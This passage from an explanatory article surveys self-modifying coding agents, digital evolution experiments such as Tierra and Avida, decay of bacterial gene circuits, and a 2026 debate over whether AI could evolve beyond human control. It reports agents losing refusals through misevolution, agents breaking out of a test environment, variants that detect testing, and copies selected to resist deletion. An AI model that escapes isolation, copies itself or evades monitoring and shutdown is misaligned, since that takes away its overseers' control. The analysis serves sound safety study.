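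For each agent, the system draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the successes and failures of that agent's family, and picks the agent with the highest draw. Families with few results have wide distributions, so their agents are sometimes chosen even when another family has a higher success rate. The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, whereas the Darwin version tests each new agent in a fixed series of stages. Wang and colleagues reported better results than the Darwin version on both benchmarks with less computing time.

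*Hyperagents*, from March 2026, lets agents edit the procedure that produces the improvements, which was one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A bad edit can do more harm as a result, since it can affect how every later change is made.

The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 keeps the Huxley version's search but gives the agent more information when it edits itself. Earlier versions showed the agent the record of one failed task. The Mendel version can also show the agent how it did on two different tasks, or how an agent from another branch of the archive did on the same task. The agent has to work out what the other agent did better and build something similar for itself, without copying the other's code.

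Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which each task depends on several components of the agent. Suppose a failed task uses five components, one of which is faulty. An editor who picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only two components with the first, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help in this model and simulate the consequences. However, the simulation takes the size of the advantage as an input, so only the experiments can show whether language models diagnose faults better by comparing tasks.

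In those experiments, evolving the scaffold raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues also report consistent gains over earlier methods on both benchmarks. They point out that the small model outscored GPT-5, which by an outside estimate has about 117 times as many parameters. But GPT-5's score came from a public leaderboard, so the small model had a scaffold evolved for this kind of task and GPT-5 was tested without it. The difference between the Darwin version's 30.7% and the newer system's 93.3% does not measure progress in self-modification either, because the two systems used different models and started from very different scores.

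### Side effects that the score leaves out

A self-modifying agent can improve at its task while getting worse at something nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues looked for this in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests after building up memories of earlier tasks. Others created or reused tools with security weaknesses.

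An agent can become less safe in this way without trying to. If selection rewards only completed tasks, a change that also weakens a safeguard isn't penalized. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own system, and add that such a loop could make the problem worse over successive generations. They suggest including safety in the score, and perhaps keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it. Scoring safety still depends on someone thinking of the right tests. Keeping one part fixed gives up some of the freedom that made self-modification attractive, but it would restore something like the fixed acceptance rule that the Gödel machine starts with.

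### How far the loop goes

Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into those that change the weights of their language model and those that change the scaffold around it. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines all change the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that their system is limited by its model's abilities, and leave training a new model to future work. In all three experiments, people chose the model and the benchmark and wrote the search procedure, so none of them shows unrestricted self-improvement.

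Self-improvement could still speed up within those limits if each improved agent were better at making the next improvement. Later agents did prove to be more useful editors than the original agent, which made all the edits in the control, but this does not show that the rate of improvement keeps rising.

A steepening score curve would not settle the matter either. In Liu and colleagues' model, an agent with L components, d of them faulty, solves a task that needs k randomly chosen components with probability

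((L − d) / L)^k

If an agent has 100 components, 20 of them faulty, and each task needs five components to work, repairing ten of the faults raises the success rate from about 33% to 59%. Repairing the other ten raises it to 100%. The second ten repairs add 41 percentage points and the first ten only 26, although the agent has not become any faster at repairing itself. A better test would give early and late agents the same faulty program and the same budget, and compare how much each improved it.

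According to the survey's discussion of EURISKO, modern systems still need reliable ways to evaluate and verify their own changes without a person doing it. Benchmarks meet this need only to the extent that their tests are correct and cover what people care about.

AI companies run a larger version of the loop, in which models help build their successors and people direct much of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The figure measures who leads the research, not how fast it advances, so it could rise whether progress is steady or accelerating.

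## Selection that no one directs, 1991 to 2026

Selection among self-modifying coding agents was directed, because people chose the benchmarks used to decide which agents had offspring. Selection can also be undirected, with nobody setting a score. If programs copy themselves with occasional errors, and some of the errors affect how many copies a program leaves, the better copiers become more common.

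The difference between directed and undirected selection matters most for control. In a directed search, people who dislike the results can change the score or stop making copies. They can do neither in undirected selection, because it has no score and the programs copy themselves. They can still change the programs' surroundings, but they may not know which change will have the effect they want.

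### How a better copier takes over

Suppose one program in 10,000 copies itself 10% faster than the rest. At first there are 9,999 ordinary programs for each faster one. Every generation multiplies the ratio of faster to ordinary programs by 1.1, so the two kinds are equally common after n generations, where

1.1ⁿ = 9,999, which gives n = ln 9,999 / ln 1.1 ≈ 97

| Generation | Faster copier's share of the population |
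|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 48 | 1% |
| 97 | 51% |
| 145 | 99% |

The variant stays below 1% for about half of the 97 generations, so people who check a small sample could easily miss it. In this calculation, it spreads just as quickly whether it does its intended job better, worse or not at all.

The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that there are enough copies for luck not to matter. A line that starts from a single copy has only about an 18% chance of lasting if each copy leaves 1.1 offspring on average and the number varies at random. A variant with a smaller advantage also spreads more slowly. With an advantage of 1%, it would need about 926 generations to reach half the population.

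### Parasites in a computer's memory

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to study undirected selection in machine code, and described it in 1991. He wrote a single program of 80 instructions and let it multiply in a shared memory. The program located its own beginning and end, allocated space for a daughter program, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the daughter running. Random bit flips in the memory mutated the programs. When the memory filled up, a part of the system called the reaper removed old or faulty programs.

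Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions do nothing when they run. They form twelve groups of four, and each group labels a place in the code, such as the start of the copying routine. A program that needs the routine searches memory for the matching label.

Ray set no target, but shorter programs take less time to copy and so tend to leave more descendants. According to the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

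Other programs became parasites. They lost almost half of their code and ran a neighbour's copy of the missing part instead. Ray (1996, *parasites*) writes that they could copy themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only half as much to copy.

A parasite's advantage shrinks as it spreads, whereas the calculation assumed a constant 10%. When parasites crowd out their hosts, many parasites fail to find a host, so the two populations rise and fall in turn. In some runs, hosts became immune, and parasites evolved to overcome the immunity. Some hosts became "hyper-parasites", which exploited the parasites. In uniform populations, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats then invaded the groups.

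"I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told *Messenger*. He could still work out what they did, because he could inspect any program without disturbing it. He did not choose what evolved, but he could stop the experiment at any time because the programs ran only on a simulated computer.

In his 1991 paper, *An Approach to the Synthesis*, Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity, because similar sets of instructions can carry out any computation. But the fact that instructions can express complex programs doesn't show that selection will produce them, and in Tierra selection often produced smaller programs.

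### A record of every mutation

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how complex functions evolve, using a similar system called Avida. Its organisms also copied themselves, but the researchers gave extra running time to any that performed logic functions on 32-bit strings. Performing NAND, one of the simplest functions, doubled an organism's speed, while performing EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs 1 wherever its two inputs have the same bit, and it takes at least five NAND operations.

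Selection in Avida was therefore partly directed. The researchers chose which functions to reward but not which organisms to copy, and organisms could also gain an advantage by copying themselves more efficiently.

The researchers started 50 populations from the same ancestor, which could not perform any logic functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them, after 51 to 721 steps, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. No particular simpler function had to evolve first. When the researchers withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

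They traced one line of descent in full. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110 destroyed NAND and more than halved the organism's fitness, and only two organisms ever had that version of the program. The next mutation produced EQU but destroyed AND. Gaining EQU multiplied the reward by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so the reward rose to 8 times the parent's.

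The line might have survived the harmful mutation at step 110 by luck, or EQU might have depended on that mutation. To find out, the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary.

They also replaced each of the organism's 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. For 35 of them, the organism could then no longer perform EQU. This method can undercount the instructions needed for EQU, because some organisms have backup instructions. In one such organism they found only 17 necessary instructions, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program for EQU that they could write.

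Nobody could have predicted which populations would evolve EQU, or by what route. But the researchers had a record of every ancestor and could undo a mutation and run the program again, so they could explain the result afterwards better than Thompson and Layzell could explain the tone detector. The result also depended heavily on the rewards, since 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing.

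### Copying that starts from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself. The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code in several simple programming languages, including variants of the deliberately minimal Brainfuck. The programs could modify themselves and one another. Self-copying programs tended to arise, with or without random background mutation, although the researchers had neither set a goal nor supplied a self-copying program. More complex behaviour followed.

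The shorter a self-copying program can be, the less surprising this is. If a copying loop needs five particular symbols in a row, in a language with ten symbols, then five random symbols have a 1 in 100,000 chance of forming it. If 1,000 random programs each have 60 places where the loop could start, the chance that at least one program contains it is about 45%. If the loop needed 20 particular symbols, the chance would be less than one in a million billion.

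Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in another language, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 experiments, thanks a colleague for raising the question of how quickly randomness finds such programs. If random search finds the first copier easily, interactions between programs explain less of how copying starts, though they still determine what spreads afterwards.

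People also still set the rules of this world. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs ran on a fixed interpreter. They could change their code but not what each instruction meant.

### Bacteria that lose their circuits

Undirected selection also acts on designed machines that reproduce. Engineers insert gene circuits into bacteria to make them do something useful, such as producing a protein in response to a chemical. Running the circuit uses some of the cell's resources. The review *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine* explains that mutants with a broken or weakened circuit therefore grow faster and spread.

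Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, measured how long two genetic circuits kept working in the bacterium *E. coli*. One of them, T9002, lost its function in less than 20 generations. The same kind of mutation repeatedly caused the failure by deleting the DNA between two terminators with matching sequences. Terminators are stretches of DNA that mark where a cell should stop reading a gene.

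The researchers built six new versions of the circuit, each with a different terminator at the end. They measured the circuit's evolutionary half-life, which is the number of generations before its output falls by half. It more than doubled when the two terminators had no matching sequence.

The formula for the faster copier gives a rough idea of what such a redesign has to achieve. If broken cells start at 1 in 10,000 and grow 10% faster than working ones, they reach half the population in 97 generations. Halving their advantage to 5% raises the time to 189 generations. To get the same delay by making broken cells rarer, engineers would have to cut their starting share to about 1 in 65 million. The formula ignores the new mutants that real populations keep producing.

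In *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits*, Byrom and Darlington (2025) modelled circuits that adjust their own activity. Feedback from the circuit's output helped most in the short term, while feedback from the cell's growth extended the circuits' half-life. No single design was best on every measure. The review reports an almost threefold gain in half-life, but only in simulation.

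Engineers can therefore forecast this kind of failure and delay it without knowing which cell will mutate first. A broken circuit burdens the cell less than a working one, so engineers know that selection will favour its loss. Ray did not have this advantage, because Tierra's programs gained new abilities, which are harder to foresee.

### The case that AI could evolve

In April 2026 *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI* by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had compared dangerous AI agents to an invasive species in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

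Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which appear even in very simple systems such as Tierra.

They also doubt that AI developers will keep the kind of control that breeders have over animals. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as the taste of their milk, that do not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive capacity. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the three researchers as saying that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

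This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 20 of 100 variants can tell when people are testing them. If this ability has no effect on benchmark scores, the ten highest-scoring variants will include two of them on average. If the ability makes a variant three times as likely to reach the top ten, the average rises to more than four.

Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This shows that a program can become more capable without becoming harder to control, but skill at chess gives a program no way to affect its supervision. The argument is harder to apply to coding agents, because some of the skills that raise their scores, such as running commands and finding faults in software, would also help them copy themselves.

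Testing may also miss the problem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts this but points out that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Breeding is a weaker precedent for rare failures, because one dangerous dog harms a few people, while a fault in a model is present in every copy.

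### What AI systems can already do

A system could have some of the ingredients of evolution without evolving. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five properties that regulators should check for. The list can also be used to compare the argument with existing systems.

| Property | Evidence so far | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without human help | Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some by exploiting security flaws | No evidence of long-lasting lineages outside experiments |
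| Inherited changes | Prompts, memories, code and model weights can all pass to later versions | People usually decide which versions to keep |
| Variation | Fine-tuning, merging of models and agents that edit their own code | People usually start the process |
| Selection | Benchmarks, user preferences and markets | Mostly human choices |
| Access to the outside world | Browsers, command lines and cloud services | Permissions and isolation, which can fail |

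Each ingredient of undirected evolution exists, but mostly in different systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine combined inheritance, variation and selection, and Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose its benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduced on their own outside the experiment. Müller and colleagues also cite agents that can copy themselves, but say that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution.

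In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's second essay described the attack as functional self-preservation and replication. The attack is strong evidence that isolation can fail. But evolution also requires inherited differences that affect which agents persist, and the reader pointed to none.

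Many outside developers already copy and modify models whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Downstream users may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters, even if the original company selected for obedience. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, as with medieval crops and dogs. He is right that the selection isn't blind, but a model that criminals have bred for crime is under their control rather than that of its original developer or the public.

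### What the comparison with organisms assumes

A gene that helps its carrier leave more offspring becomes more common, and in this sense organisms are selfish. Boudry argues that a deployed language model isn't selfish in this way, since its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks its apparent deception is imitation of human text. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people, whatever the deception's origin. Both can be right, because imitated deception can do harm but becomes an evolved trait only if the deceptive versions leave more copies.

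In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, with a process being less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents plan and direct it. Müller's group expects foresight to make AI evolution faster than biological evolution. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with how bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

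The two views are compatible because the effect of foresight depends on who has it. Selection stays directed if people do the planning, but planning by programs to keep copying themselves only helps them spread faster.

Even an escaped system would start with traits that people had selected. Another of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs are still much tamer than wolves. How long such traits last depends on how much they slow copying. If disobedient programs copied themselves 10% faster than obedient ones, they could again go from 1 in 10,000 to half the population in 97 generations. The bacteria took fewer than 20 generations to lose a circuit that people had given them.

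Boudry expects drives such as self-preservation to take thousands or even millions of rounds of blind selection to evolve. A million generations take two million years for animals that breed every two years, but just under two years for a program that copies itself every minute. Large AI models would copy themselves much more slowly, because each copy requires transferring a huge file and finding expensive chips to run it on.

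### Trying to stop something that evolves

Müller and colleagues warn that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for ways to evade control unless the attempt is completely effective. Suppose operators try to delete a rogue program, and 1 in 10,000 copies is partly resistant to deletion. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply back to the original number. Resistant copies make up 0.5% of the total after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

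Boudry accepts this mechanism and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. But computer viruses need direct intervention to mutate and evolve, as Lenski and colleagues note, so they are an imperfect precedent.

He also says that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but acknowledges that human hunters wiped out several large animal species. He argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas escaped AI would face other AI systems under human control. That defence depends on people keeping control of those systems.

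The two sides disagree more about how urgent the danger is than about what to forbid. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control, and argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

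Rana and Singh propose more specific rules. They say agents should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should test whether they can shut their agents down. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of how each version's prompts, memory, tools and model descend from earlier ones. In Avida, similar records let researchers trace EQU back to a single harmful mutation, but those researchers had every organism on their own computers. If a model's weights are public, anyone can modify a copy without telling its original developer.
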